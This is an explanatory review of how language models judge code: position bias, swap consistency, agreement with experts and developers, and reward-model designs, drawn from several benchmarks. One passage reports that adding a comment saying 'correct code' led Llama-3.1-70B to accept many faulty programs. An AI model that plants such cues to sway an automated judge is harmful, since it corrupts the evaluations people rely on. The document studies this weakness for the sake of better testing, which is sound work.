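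Reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model's choices more consistent with its words, though. When Xu and colleagues asked models to explain the belief behind a choice before making it, consistency rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for GPT-4 and from 0.66 to 0.69 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but fell from 0.54 to 0.48 for ChatGLM3-6B. They noticed that the explanations were often reasonable but still contradicted the model's abstract statements.

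Quantisation is a smaller worry. To save memory, the researchers ran some of the larger models, including Llama3-70B, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-Coder-33B, with numbers stored in 8 bits. The rounding could change which letter a model picks when A and B are almost equally likely. It can't easily explain the locks, because the researchers don't name Qwen3-8B or DeepSeek-R1-14B as quantised, and Llama3-70B had the highest SAS of any open-weight model despite being quantised.

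Mokhova and colleagues argue that the wording of the prompt is unlikely to matter much, because the results were similar across models and set-ups. Their argument is more convincing for SAS than for CS. Most of the low SAS values stayed low in all three set-ups, though Llama3-8B's rose from 0.14 to 0.48 with worked examples. CS changed so much that a ranking of models by CS would depend on the prompt.

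All the programs were in Python, and the open-weight models date from 2023 to 2025. Lukassen and colleagues found much smaller order effects in general models from 2026, at least with prompts that asked for a short explanation. Newer judges might therefore also be more consistent between words and code.

### When words and code should disagree

A mismatch isn't always a fault in the judge, because a program shows other traits besides the one named in the description. In one published example, programs had to solve the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. They had to return both the best value and the chosen items. GPT-5-mini strongly preferred a slow program that tries every combination, partly because the faster program returned only the value. A judge could sensibly choose "less computationally complex" in words and then reject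 a fast program that doesn't return the chosen items.

The description can also fit the code badly. In another example, both programs compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. GPT-5-mini's comment describes option A as the plain version of Euclid's algorithm and option B as an extended version that does additional arithmetic, but the description of A is "More computationally complex code". If the comment is accurate, a judge that prefers less computation would pick B from the descriptions and A from the code, and would lose a point even though both choices match its preference.

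Two checks would reduce this problem. Before the test, people seeing the descriptions for the first time can match them to the programs, and the tester can drop any pair they get wrong. The tester can also ask the judge a factual question, such as which program has more comments. If the judge can't answer reliably with the programs shown in both orders, a mismatch reflects poor recognition of the trait, and the judge's preferences remain unknown.

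### A cleaner test

If the budget allows only two calls per pair, the tester should randomise the slots separately for the descriptions and for the code. A judge that always answers A then has an expected CS of 0.5 instead of 1. A judge that answers at random also has an expected CS of 0.5, so the tester can't distinguish the two from the score.

It is better to call the judge four times per pair, showing it the descriptions in both orders and the code in both orders. The tester keeps a pair only if the judge picked the same description both times and the same program both times. Text–code consistency is the share of kept pairs on which the chosen description matches the chosen program.

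If 350 of 1,000 pairs survive both swaps and 280 of those match, the judge's text–code consistency is 80%, measured on 35% of the pairs. The result should include both percentages, because the surviving pairs are mostly ones on which the judge has a strong preference, and consistency on the rest could be much lower. A fully locked judge has no surviving pairs, so it gets no score.

A model choosing at random would still keep its choice in both words and code on about a quarter of pairs, and the two choices would match on about half of those.

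The results should also be separate for each trait. Since the descriptions hardly change from one pair to the next, a judge may give the same answer in words every time. If it always chooses "fewer comments" in words and the shorter program in code, it will appear consistent on commenting, because programs with fewer comments tend to be shorter. Always choosing the shorter program could also produce a low score on modularity.

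With an open-weight judge, the tester can keep the unstable pairs. The log-odds calculation gives a candidate's pull, d, separately for the descriptions and the code. If d is clearly different from zero and favours the same program in both, the judge has the same preference in both, even when the slot decides which letter it prints. Xu and colleagues compared the first-token probabilities of Llama-3-70B, a base model, on abstract and practical questions. The probabilities were very similar (0.96 on a scale where 1 means identical), but the printed answers matched only 67% of the time. The researchers attribute this to weak beliefs in base models, which leave A and B almost equally likely.

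Another option is to let the judge decline to choose. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. When Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had to choose every time, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers left those answers out, the correlation rose to about 0.7.

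Qwen3-8B mostly answered "Depends" when given that option. This fits the idea that some of the letters it chose when forced to answer about code don't express a preference, although the questions that offered "Depends" were about values, not programs.

When Mahajan and colleagues also let models decline to choose in the dilemmas, many declined so often that few decisive choices remained, and the correlations fell to around zero or below. For a test of words and code, it seems better to allow a neutral answer for the descriptions, force the choice between programs, and use the swap to remove unstable verdicts.

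### Ratings compared with the experts'

Mokhova and colleagues also gave five models the same task as their 73 experts. The task was to rate each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), given the descriptions, the code and an explanation of the trait. They say they chose the models by their combined CS and SAS, but they left out Gemini 3, which had the highest total of the commercial models.

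The table shows two measures. Disagreement is in points on the scale, and smaller is better. Divergence compares how often a model and the experts give each rating, and it is 0 if the frequencies match.

| Rater | Commenting | Complexity | Modularity | Readability | Overall disagreement | Overall divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.93 | 1.67 | 1.81 | 1.49 | 1.74 | – |
| Llama3-70B | 2.29 | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.57 |
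| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.85 | 1.09 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-16B | 1.64 | 1.92 | 1.95 | 2.12 | 1.89 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.31 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.56 | 1.85 | 0.12 |
| Claude 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.46 | 1.29 | 1.49 | 0.28 |

The experts' figure in the first row is the average distance between two experts, while a model's figure is its distance from the experts' mean. The distance from the mean is usually smaller because averaging cancels some of the differences, so Qwen3-Coder-30B's lower figure does not by itself show that it agrees with the experts better than they agree with each other. With three experts per pair, the distance of each from the mean of the other two would average between 1.31 and 1.74. Llama3-70B and Claude 4.5 fall inside that range, and Qwen3-Coder-30B is only just below it.

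A model can have low disagreement with experts without making any judgment about individual programs. On readability, Qwen3-Coder-30B had the lowest disagreement of all, at 1.02, but its ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.022 with the experts'. Its ratings were close to the experts' average but barely tracked which pairs the experts rated higher or lower. Claude 4.5 had a larger disagreement, at 1.29, but a much higher correlation, at 0.316. Over all four traits, the two models had similar correlations, at 0.447 for Claude and 0.416 for Qwen.

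Conversely, GPT-5-mini's ratings had nearly the same spread as the experts', but it often gave them to different pairs. Shuffling the experts' own ratings among the pairs would also preserve their spread, giving a divergence of zero without any real agreement.

All three open-weight models had heavily skewed ratings. Mokhova and colleagues report that most of the models they tested used the ends of the scale almost exclusively, while the experts used the whole range. A model that rates mostly at the extremes overstates weak preferences, and anyone who trains on its ratings would treat a slight difference in style as decisive.

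DeepSeek-GRM-16B had the highest divergence. The researchers suggest that its small size may be responsible, but size doesn't explain why it had the lowest disagreement of any model on commenting and the highest on the other three traits. That pattern could arise if the model kept favoring the same slot, and the experts tended to prefer the programs in that slot on commenting and the programs in the other slot on the remaining traits.

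Swapping the two programs would test whether a judge favors one slot. On a scale from 0 to 5, a judge that rates a pair 4 should rate it 1 after the swap, so the two ratings should add up to 5. If they add up to 10, the judge strongly prefers whatever is in slot B.

To see why GPT-5-mini disagreed with the experts, the researchers read 20 randomly chosen pairs rated for complexity where at least one expert had disagreed with the model. They found that the model's ratings relied on requirements the problem hadn't stated, were influenced by other traits such as readability, and sometimes reflected bad reasoning about algorithms, such as a strong preference for bubble sort over merge sort, which is normally much faster on long lists.

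That example is debatable. GPT-5-mini generated the objection that this merge sort repeatedly removes the first item of a Python list. Each removal shifts all the remaining items, so the running time can grow with the square of the list's length, as it does for bubble sort. Two of the three experts also gave the pair a 1, which favours bubble sort if they saw the programs in the same order.

The order of the options is uncertain because option A is merge sort in the third expert's written comment but bubble sort in GPT-5-mini's. The letters are also reversed in one of the examples about common divisors. In both cases the expert's numerical rating fits GPT-5-mini's order but the written comment doesn't, so anyone reusing the comments would do better to match them to the code than to rely on the letters.

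## Judging code against test results and developers' choices

In July 2025, *CodeJudgeBench* scored 26 judges on 5,352 pairs that, unlike questions of style, have correct answers determined by test results.

The problems come from programming competitions held between May 2023 and April 2025. Strong closed models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote most of the candidate programs, so the faulty ones are often nearly right. General models are prompted to write their own solution, compare both candidates with it and name the better one, with no option to declare a tie. Each judge sees every pair twice, once with the correct program first and once with it second, and its score is the average of the two accuracies.

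### Accuracy on pairs with a right answer

| Judge | Kind | Code generation | Repair | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Code-tuned | 58.9% | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.2% |
| Prometheus-14B | Judge-tuned | 59.1% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| Self-Taught-70B | Judge-tuned | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Judge-tuned | 59.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% | 56.0% |
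| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 74.9% | 75.1% | 67.3% | 72.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Reasoning | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Reasoning, code-tuned | 65.9% | 68.5% | 63.5% | 66.0% |
| RM-R1-32B | Reasoning, judge-tuned | 65.8% | 63.9% | 58.2% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed, reasoning | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |

Long reasoning before the verdict matters more here than size or specialised training. Qwen3-8B beats judge-tuned models with nearly nine times as many parameters. But the benchmark includes no open-weight chat model that lacks both long reasoning and specialised training, so the low scores in the first four rows don't show that specialised training hurt. Closed models without long reasoning scored about as low (59.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 54.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash).

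The benchmark also sorts pairs by difficulty. Qwen3-8B was right on 93.5% of the easy code-generation pairs, 78.1% of the medium ones and 47.8% of the hard ones. Scores below 50% on hard pairs are partly an artefact of this sorting, because a pair counts as hard when many of the strongest judges get it wrong.

A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the code. Given the code alone, QwQ-32B was right on 88% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Teams should therefore test a judge on programs written by the same model whose code it will judge.

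When judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, about half the code-generation pairs ended in ties. Qwen3-8B scored the correct program higher on 38.7% of pairs, scored the wrong one higher on 9.7%, and gave both the same score on 51.6%. When the scores differed, it favored the correct program 80% of the time. If ties were broken by coin toss, its accuracy would be about 64%, compared with 71% when it saw both programs together.

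### What the average over both orders hides

To see what the averaged score says about position bias, sort the pairs by the judge's two verdicts. Let K be the share of pairs on which it picks the correct program both times, and W the share on which it picks the wrong program both times. P and R are now the primacy and recency rates. The judge is right on K + P of the pairs when the correct program comes first, and on K + R when it comes second. Since the four shares add up to 1,

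average accuracy = K + (P + R)/2 = 1/2 + (K − W)/2

A fully locked judge never picks the same program twice, so K and W are both 0 and its accuracy is exactly 50% on any set of pairs. A judge that answers at random also scores about 50%. Prometheus-14B's 49.3% on unit tests could therefore come from a lock, from random answers, or from stable verdicts that are wrong about as often as right.

Scores well above 50% are more informative. Swap consistency is K + W, which can't be smaller than K − W, so

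swap consistency ≥ 2 × average accuracy − 1

Qwen3-8B must therefore have picked the same program in both orders on at least 42% of the code-generation pairs, and on at least 87% of the easy ones. The minimum for its unit-test verdicts is only 8%.

The gap between the two accuracies equals P − R. The largest gaps in *CodeJudgeBench* were about 14 points, whereas a judge that always picked the same slot would have a gap of 100 points. RM-R1-32B and the closed Claude 3.7 Sonnet favoured the second slot on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct program first on code generation and second on repairs, another case of slot preference changing with the task. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the smallest gaps, although flips in opposite directions cancel out in this measure too.

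Position bias matters more when a judge has to prefer one program to several others. In a further test, a judge passed a problem only if it preferred a correct program to every faulty one. AceReason-Nemotron-14B, a reasoning model trained on mathematics and code, was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-14B on single code-generation pairs (72.9% against 72.4%). But when Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the programs, AceReason-Nemotron-14B passed only 29.9% of the problems, against 37.2% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers think position bias is the likely reason.

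Zhao and colleagues ran two smaller open-weight judges on the same pairs in April 2026. The table shows how accurate the judges were when they were given no notes about who had supposedly written the programs.

| Task | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct second | Qwen3-4B, correct first | Qwen3-4B, correct second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% |
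| Repair | 67.4% | 49.3% | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| Unit tests | 62.4% | 38.0% | 58.4% | 71.1% |

The two models lean towards opposite slots. On unit tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B averages 50.2%, almost exactly what a judge locked to one slot would score, but its 24-point gap is much too small for a locked judge. These results fit a nearly random judge that leans towards slot A. Qwen3-4B's figures are less reliable because it gave no readable verdict on more than half of the prompts.

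### Why Qwen3-8B was locked in one study and not in another

In the study by Mokhova and colleagues, Qwen3-8B almost never kept its choice when the options changed places, but on verified code pairs it did so at least 42% of the time. Its tendency to almost always choose by position therefore can't be a fixed property of the model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B shows the same contrast, with a swap score of 0.00 in one study and 64.2% accuracy on code generation in the other.

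The most likely cause is that the prompt asks for only a letter, so the model has to answer without first tracing what either program does.

The pairs also differ. A program that fails its tests gives the judge a reason to reject it in either position, but the amount of commenting may create only a faint preference, and Brocai and Becker found that flips occur mostly on close pairs. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama3-70B kept its choice on 55% of the same style pairs, though style may influence the two models to different degrees.

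Greedy decoding could contribute by turning a slight lean towards one slot into a verdict for that slot in both orders. Random sampling would make some verdicts consistent, but it could not produce the accuracies above. If a judge picks the same slot in both orders under greedy decoding, that slot has a probability above one half each time. With sampling, the judge would be right at most 100% of the time when the correct answer is in that slot and less than 50% of the time when it is in the other. Its average accuracy would therefore be below 75%, whereas Qwen3-8B scored 93.5% on easy pairs.

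The software could also have caused the repeated letters. Both models normally write out their reasoning before answering, so a short output limit combined with a faulty parser could have produced them. Mokhova and colleagues raised the limit in some cases to prevent this, but only the raw outputs would show whether it worked for these models.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a close relative with no reasoning mode, gave inconsistent verdicts on 44.4% of 1,120 pairs of text answers in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). That rate is high but far from a lock, which suggests that small Qwen models don't always lock when they judge without long reasoning. Llama3-8B-Instruct was inconsistent on 76.2%.

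A tester could settle the question by running Qwen3-8B on both kinds of pair with both kinds of prompt. The table shows the swap consistency that each explanation predicts.

| Pairs | Prompt | If missing reasoning causes the lock | If faint preferences cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One program fails its tests | Letter only | Near 0% | Well above 0% |
| One program fails its tests | Reasoning first | Well above 0% | Well above 0% |
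| Programs differ in style | Letter only | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Programs differ in style | Reasoning first | Well above 0% | Near 0% |

The results in the first and last rows distinguish between the two. Fifty pairs per row would be plenty to tell 0% from 40%. The tester should also record the probabilities of A and B with the letter-only prompt, to rule out greedy decoding as an explanation, and save every raw output to check the parser.

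### Agreement with developers' choices

Passing the tests is only part of what developers want from code. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of 13 judges with choices developers had made while working. Their framework, TRACE, covers completions offered inside a code editor, edits developers requested in words, and chat answers about code, with about 500 pairs of each. They prompted the judges to give a short explanation and then a verdict, and to ignore the order of each pair.

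TRACE reports two accuracies. The higher one, positionally consistent accuracy, leaves out every pair on which the verdict changed with the order, so it is K/(K + W) in the terms used above. The paper doesn't explain how the lower one treats flips, but the numbers fit only if flips and unreadable answers count as errors, which makes the lower accuracy equal to K. For Atla Selene 70B, a judge-tuned model, the lower accuracy on chat is 24.4% (122 correct verdicts out of 500 pairs) and the higher is 67.40% (the same 122 out of 181).

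Dividing the lower accuracy by the higher therefore gives the share of pairs on which the judge gave a readable verdict and kept it after the swap. For Selene 70B, that share is 181 of 500 pairs, or 36%. The next table lists this share first, then how often the kept verdicts matched the developer's choice.

| Judge | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene Mini 8B (judge-tuned) | 64% / 59% | 61% / 52% | 30% / 64% |
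| Atla Selene 70B (judge-tuned) | 74% / 62% | 56% / 54% | 36% / 67% |
| Prometheus 2 7B (judge-tuned) | 55% / 54% | 50% / 52% | 43% / 59% |
| Skywork Critic 70B (judge-tuned) | 77% / 63% | 57% / 56% | 83% / 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (general) | 75% / 62% | 61% / 52% | 42% / 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 62% / 66% | 55% / 52% | 70% / 65% |
| GPT-5 (closed) | 86% / 63% | 76% / 53% | 83% / 62% |

(The two scalar reward models in the study score each candidate separately, so their two accuracies are identical.)

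The lower accuracy counts only pairs where the judge picks the developer's choice in both orders, so random guessing would score 25% and a judge that always picks the same position would score 0%. Selene's 24.4% would become about 56% under *CodeJudgeBench*'s averaging if all its lost verdicts were flips.

Mittal and colleagues attribute the gap between the two accuracies to strong position bias. Some of the gap could be noise, since a judge that picked at random would have a gap of 25 points. They don't report repeat runs of the judges or which position the judges favoured when their choices flipped.

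Truncation probably hurt some judges as well. Selene 70B could read only 4,096 tokens, and the published accuracies imply that 398 of its 500 chat prompts were cut because they were too long. It was right in both orders on 22% of those, compared with 33% of the 102 prompts that fit. Even 33% is not far above the 25% expected from coin tossing.

In every completion pair, the developer had accepted the second suggestion. Mittal and colleagues kept only these cases because people may accept the first suggestion without looking at the alternative. Swapping the order was therefore essential, since a judge that always answered B would have agreed with every developer if it had seen only the original order.

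To find out how predictable developers' choices were, the researchers compared them with the majority view of human annotators on 30 pairs from each setting. The majority agreed with the developer on 83.3% of completions, 66.7% of edits and 70.0% of chat answers. Even a perfectly consistent judge with excellent taste would therefore fail to predict some of these choices. With only 30 pairs per setting, these figures are rough, and the 66.7% for edits is compatible with a true rate between about 49% and 81%.

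By the paper's count, the annotators beat the best model by 12 to 23 points. That count puts judges that see both candidates at a disadvantage, because it treats a verdict that flips when the candidates are swapped as a full error. If flips earn half a point, the best of these judges reach about 65% on completions, 54% on edits and 64% on chat. They seem weakest on edits, where even the verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right only 52% to 56% of the time, so removing position bias would not have helped much.

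### Where judges and developers differ

TRACE also tries to explain the disagreements. GPT-4o and human annotators proposed traits that distinguish the candidates, such as clarity or error handling. GPT-5.1 then recorded which candidate in each pair had more of each trait. The researchers fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared the weights on each trait. The weights differed significantly for eight traits across the three settings.

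For completions, judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code was functional and logical, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. They also gave less weight to clarity in edits. In chat, they gave more weight to explanations of the code and less to details specific to the developer's problem.

One completion task was to count, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a stock price no higher than that day's. The developer picked the version with an explicit starting case. Five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts picked the shorter version, which left that case implicit.

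Noise and position bias make a judge's verdicts harder to predict from any trait, which pulls all of its weights towards zero. A smaller weight may therefore reflect erratic verdicts rather than a weaker preference. If developers value clarity and dislike long explanations, an erratic judge will seem to undervalue clarity and overvalue long explanations. Repeating the regression on only the verdicts that stay the same after the swap would show how much of the difference remains.

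### Edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged

Editing one program isolates the effect of a single trait better than comparing different programs does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected a correct and an incorrect human-written solution to each of 200 problems in each of five programming languages. They removed all comments, then made six kinds of edit that don't change what the program does. The judge models classified one program at a time as correct or incorrect.

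The table shows how often Llama-3.1-70B called the Python programs correct.

| Edit | Correct programs | Incorrect programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 16.5% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 83.3% | 41.9% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 46.2% | 16.5% |
| Comment implying a beginner | 49.5% | 15.1% |
| Comments describing the wrong task | 24.5% | 7.0% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 50.0% | 18.1% |
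| An unused function added | 44.4% | 17.2% |

Adding a comment that said the code was correct changed more verdicts than any other edit, while renaming variables had little effect. If the comment appeared only in the incorrect program, Llama would call that program correct 42% of the time and the working program correct 49% of the time, losing most of its ability to tell them apart.

The same comment slightly raised Llama's overall accuracy, from 66% to 71% on Python and by less in C++, Java and JavaScript. Without the comment, Llama was too strict and rejected half of the working programs. The comment made it more lenient towards both working and faulty programs, which happened to offset that strictness. A tester who looked only at accuracy would have mistaken the comment for an improvement.

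Larger models were not reliably more resistant to these edits. Comments describing the wrong task changed accuracy by 19.1 points on average for Llama-3.1-70B and by 11.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Such comments are the hardest edit to call irrelevant, since a human reviewer would also have reason to check the code more carefully after reading one.

Adding more code can affect a model's verdicts even when a single addition doesn't. With eight unused functions added, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model, called 53% of incorrect Python programs correct, up from 37%. Asking the model to write test cases first reduced the average effect of the edits but did not remove it.

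*CodeJudgeBench* includes a paired version of this kind of test. Removing the comments from both programs lowered average accuracy across 12 judges from 70.3% to 69.3%. Ten of the judges got worse, with the largest drop, 3.1 points, for RM-R1-14B, while QwQ-32B improved by half a point. The paper describes the overall decline as significant, but one point is small compared with the differences between judges. The change in average accuracy also doesn't show how many verdicts changed, because changes from right to wrong cancel out changes from wrong to right.

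A more direct test would pair a program with an edited copy that does the same thing and show the two in both orders. A judge that picks the same version both times is responding to the edit. That is a fault if the question is which program is correct, but it can be reasonable if the question is which is easier to maintain, because random variable names make code harder to maintain.

### Whether specialised training made judges steadier

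The fairest comparisons are between a model and a version of it with further training. Three models in *CodeJudgeBench* started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which averages 64.7%. DeepCoder-14B, which was trained further on code, averages 66.0%, and AceReason-Nemotron-14B, which was trained on mathematics and then code, averages 73.9%. RM-R1-14B, which was trained as a judge, averages only 63.1%. The 32B version of RM-R1 also scored lower (62.6%) than the model it came from (67.7%). The researchers suspect that data for training judges contains too little code and mostly teaches general human preferences.

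These gains and losses in accuracy don't always come with matching changes in consistency. AceReason gained nine points but still had enough position bias to fail when it had to get several comparisons right in a row. RM-R1-32B, trained specifically to compare answers, favoured the answer shown second on every task.

TRACE allows one useful comparison for judge training, between Skywork Critic and Llama-3.1-70B, the model it was trained from. On chat answers, Skywork kept its verdict on 83% of pairs and Llama on 42%. The two were close on completions, at 77% and 75%, and Skywork was slightly less consistent on edits, at 57% against 61%. The large difference on chat might partly reflect formatting, since a model trained to give verdicts may produce fewer unreadable answers. The other judge-tuned models kept their verdicts on less than half of the chat pairs, partly because of truncated prompts.

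No comparison here isolates the effect of code training on swap consistency. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B was much less consistent than Qwen3-4B, but it is also smaller and older, and it doesn't reason at length. The code-specialised Qwen3-Coder-30B was more consistent than the general Qwen3-32B under Mokhova and colleagues' letter-only prompts. Code training may well help a judge find the bug in a program, as AceReason's accuracy suggests, but there is no good reason yet to expect it to reduce position bias.

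## Reward models: what a score per candidate fixes and what it does not

A scalar reward model scores one candidate at a time, so it has no position bias.

### How a model learns to score

A scalar reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model, which turns its input text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden representation, and uses the list to predict the next token. To get a score instead, developers add a small component called a linear head, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the score, r.

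Each training example is a pair in which people or tests have marked one candidate as chosen and the other as rejected. The model scores the two separately, and the difference gives a probability:

P(chosen is better) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

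If the two scores are equal, the model gives the chosen candidate a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen candidate leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2, the probability is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected candidate, so pairs it already ranks correctly and confidently have little influence. *CodeScaler* (2026) trains a reward model for programs with this same loss.

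The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two candidates for the same prompt. Adding 10 to both scores does not change it, so the loss does not make scores for different prompts comparable.

### What the arithmetic guarantees

Candidate X gets the same score whether the tester lists it first or second. In the earlier log-odds calculation, d is r(X) − r(Y) and b is always 0. Cycles are impossible, since r(X) > r(Y) and r(Y) > r(Z) imply r(X) > r(Z).

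Both guarantees hold only if each candidate's score stays the same. Rounding can shift a score slightly between runs, so if the tester scores the candidates again for every comparison, two candidates with nearly equal scores may switch order. Scoring each candidate once and storing the result prevents this.

Perfect swap consistency is therefore no evidence of good judgement, because a program that scores text by counting commas also has it, as does a reward model with random weights.

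### Reward models that read both candidates

Some generative reward models take both candidates in one prompt. RM-R1 first writes a list of criteria suited to the task, then compares the candidates against it. The order of the candidates can influence this reasoning, as it can in a chat model, and apparently did so for RM-R1-32B and DeepSeek-GRM-16B in the tests on code. A generative model can avoid this problem by judging one candidate at a time. For example, it can answer whether the candidate is good, with the probability of "Yes" used as the score.

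PairRM is a much smaller model, with 0.4 billion parameters, that outputs scores rather than text. It reads the prompt and both candidates together, so each candidate's score depends on the other candidate. The difference between the two scores, f(X, Y), measures the model's confidence that the first candidate, X, is better. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) introduced this design in *LLM-Blender* because they thought scoring candidates separately would miss subtle differences between good answers.

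Jiang and colleagues expected the order to matter, since the model's input encodes position. They shuffled the candidates during training, which encourages consistency but can't guarantee it. The guarantee comes from running both orders and subtracting:

g(X, Y) = f(X, Y) − f(Y, X)

Swapping X and Y only reverses the sign of g, so the same candidate wins. Suppose f is 1.2 with X first and 0.4 with Y first. Each pass alone favours whichever candidate comes first, but subtracting the second score from the first gives 0.8 in favour of X. This subtraction makes the winner independent of order for any judge that returns a number, however biased.

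Users can lose the guarantee without noticing, because LLM-Blender's model card for PairRM includes code that runs the model without its companion software and reads each pair in only one order.

| Design | What it reads | Can order change the winner? | Can preferences form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | One candidate | No | No |
| Generative model such as RM-R1 | Both candidates | Yes | Yes |
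| PairRM, one pass | Both candidates | Yes | Yes |
| PairRM, both orders subtracted | Both candidates, twice | No | Yes |

The last row still allows cycles because g depends on the particular pair. For example, g could rank X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X. By default, Jiang and colleagues add up each candidate's results against all the others, which gives one total per candidate and so a ranking without cycles. But adding or removing a candidate can change the totals and reverse the order of two others.

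### Accuracy on code

AceCodeRM is a scalar model trained on 89,000 pairs of good and bad programs. *CodeJudgeBench* tested two sizes:

| Model | Code generation | Repair | Unit tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM-7B | 54.0% | 45.6% | 59.2% | 52.9% |
| AceCodeRM-32B | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% | 55.3% |

The 7B version has the lowest average of all 26 judges, even though the order of the candidates can't affect its choices. But it beats Qwen3-8B by 5 points on unit tests.

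On the easy repairs, AceCodeRM-7B was right on only 37.4% of 738 pairs, too far below 50% to be explained by chance. A judge that always picks the same position gets 50% when its results are averaged over the two orders. Averaging doesn't change the accuracy of a scalar model, which scores each candidate separately, so a preference for the wrong kind of program can take it well below 50%. Repair prompts contain a faulty program and an error message, which may make them too different from the model's training pairs for it to judge them well.

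The TRACE study of developers' choices included PairRM and GRM-Gemma-2B, a scalar model trained on human preferences:

| Model | Completion | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| PairRM | 50.6% | 47.0% | 51.8% |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 60.8% | 45.8% | 53.4% |

With about 500 pairs per setting, random guessing would usually score between 45.6% and 54.4%. Only GRM-Gemma-2B's result on completions is clearly better than that. Mittal and colleagues describe both models as inherently order-invariant, but this is true of PairRM only if the software subtracts one order's score from the other's.

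PairRM's 47.0% is still the highest overall accuracy on edits of any model in the study, but only because the chat judges lose points for flips and PairRM doesn't. On completions, PairRM also scores higher than Llama-3.1-70B, 50.6% to 46.4%, but Llama would score about 59% if its flips and unreadable answers earned half a point each.

This task may be too different from PairRM's training data, which come from human preferences about summaries, answers and chats. According to its model card, PairRM agreed with people on 84.6% of a test of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, close to the 88.7% for a 2023 version of GPT-4.

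A single score also has to combine every quality a user might care about. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) tested more than 50 reward models on about 8,900 pairs of programs in eight languages. The pairs cover correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security, and the existing models had limited ability to judge anything except correctness. Paul and colleagues then trained scalar models that take the criteria in the prompt, so the same program can get one score for speed and another for readability. A tester would need such a model for the comment-style pairs, because a general score doesn't show which quality decided the ranking.

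### Ratings from one to five

Chat models can also score candidates separately, but on a short scale they often give different candidates the same score. In *CodeJudgeBench*, ten models rated programs from 1 to 5 and gave tied scores on 37% to 60% of the code-generation pairs. Qwen3-8B was typical, with ties on about half. The table shows five of the other models. Its last two columns compare accuracy when the model scores the programs separately and a coin toss breaks ties with accuracy when it sees both programs together.

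| Model | Correct program higher | Wrong program higher | Tie | Accuracy, rated separately | Accuracy, shown together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1% | 16.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 32.5% | 30.8% | 36.7% | 50.9% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.1% | 31.5% | 47.5% | 44.8% | 67.1% |

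*CodeJudgeBench* attributes the ties to the lack of a direct comparison. The coarse scale probably contributes, since two programs that look correct can both get a 5. But fewer ties don't make a judge better. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had the fewest of the ten models, and its ratings were barely more accurate than guessing. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B rated the wrong program higher more often than the correct one, which is odd enough to justify checking how the software extracted its ratings.

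Scalar reward models rarely produce ties because their scores are decimals. A lead of 0.01 counts as a win, just like a lead of 5. For a model trained with the pairwise loss, a lead of 0.01 means a 50.2% probability that the higher-scoring candidate is preferred, and a lead of 5 means 99.3%, so a tester can treat very small leads as ties.

### Rewriting a candidate without changing its meaning

Every scalar model passes the swap test, so a more useful test is to reword the candidates without changing their meaning. The ranking should stay the same.

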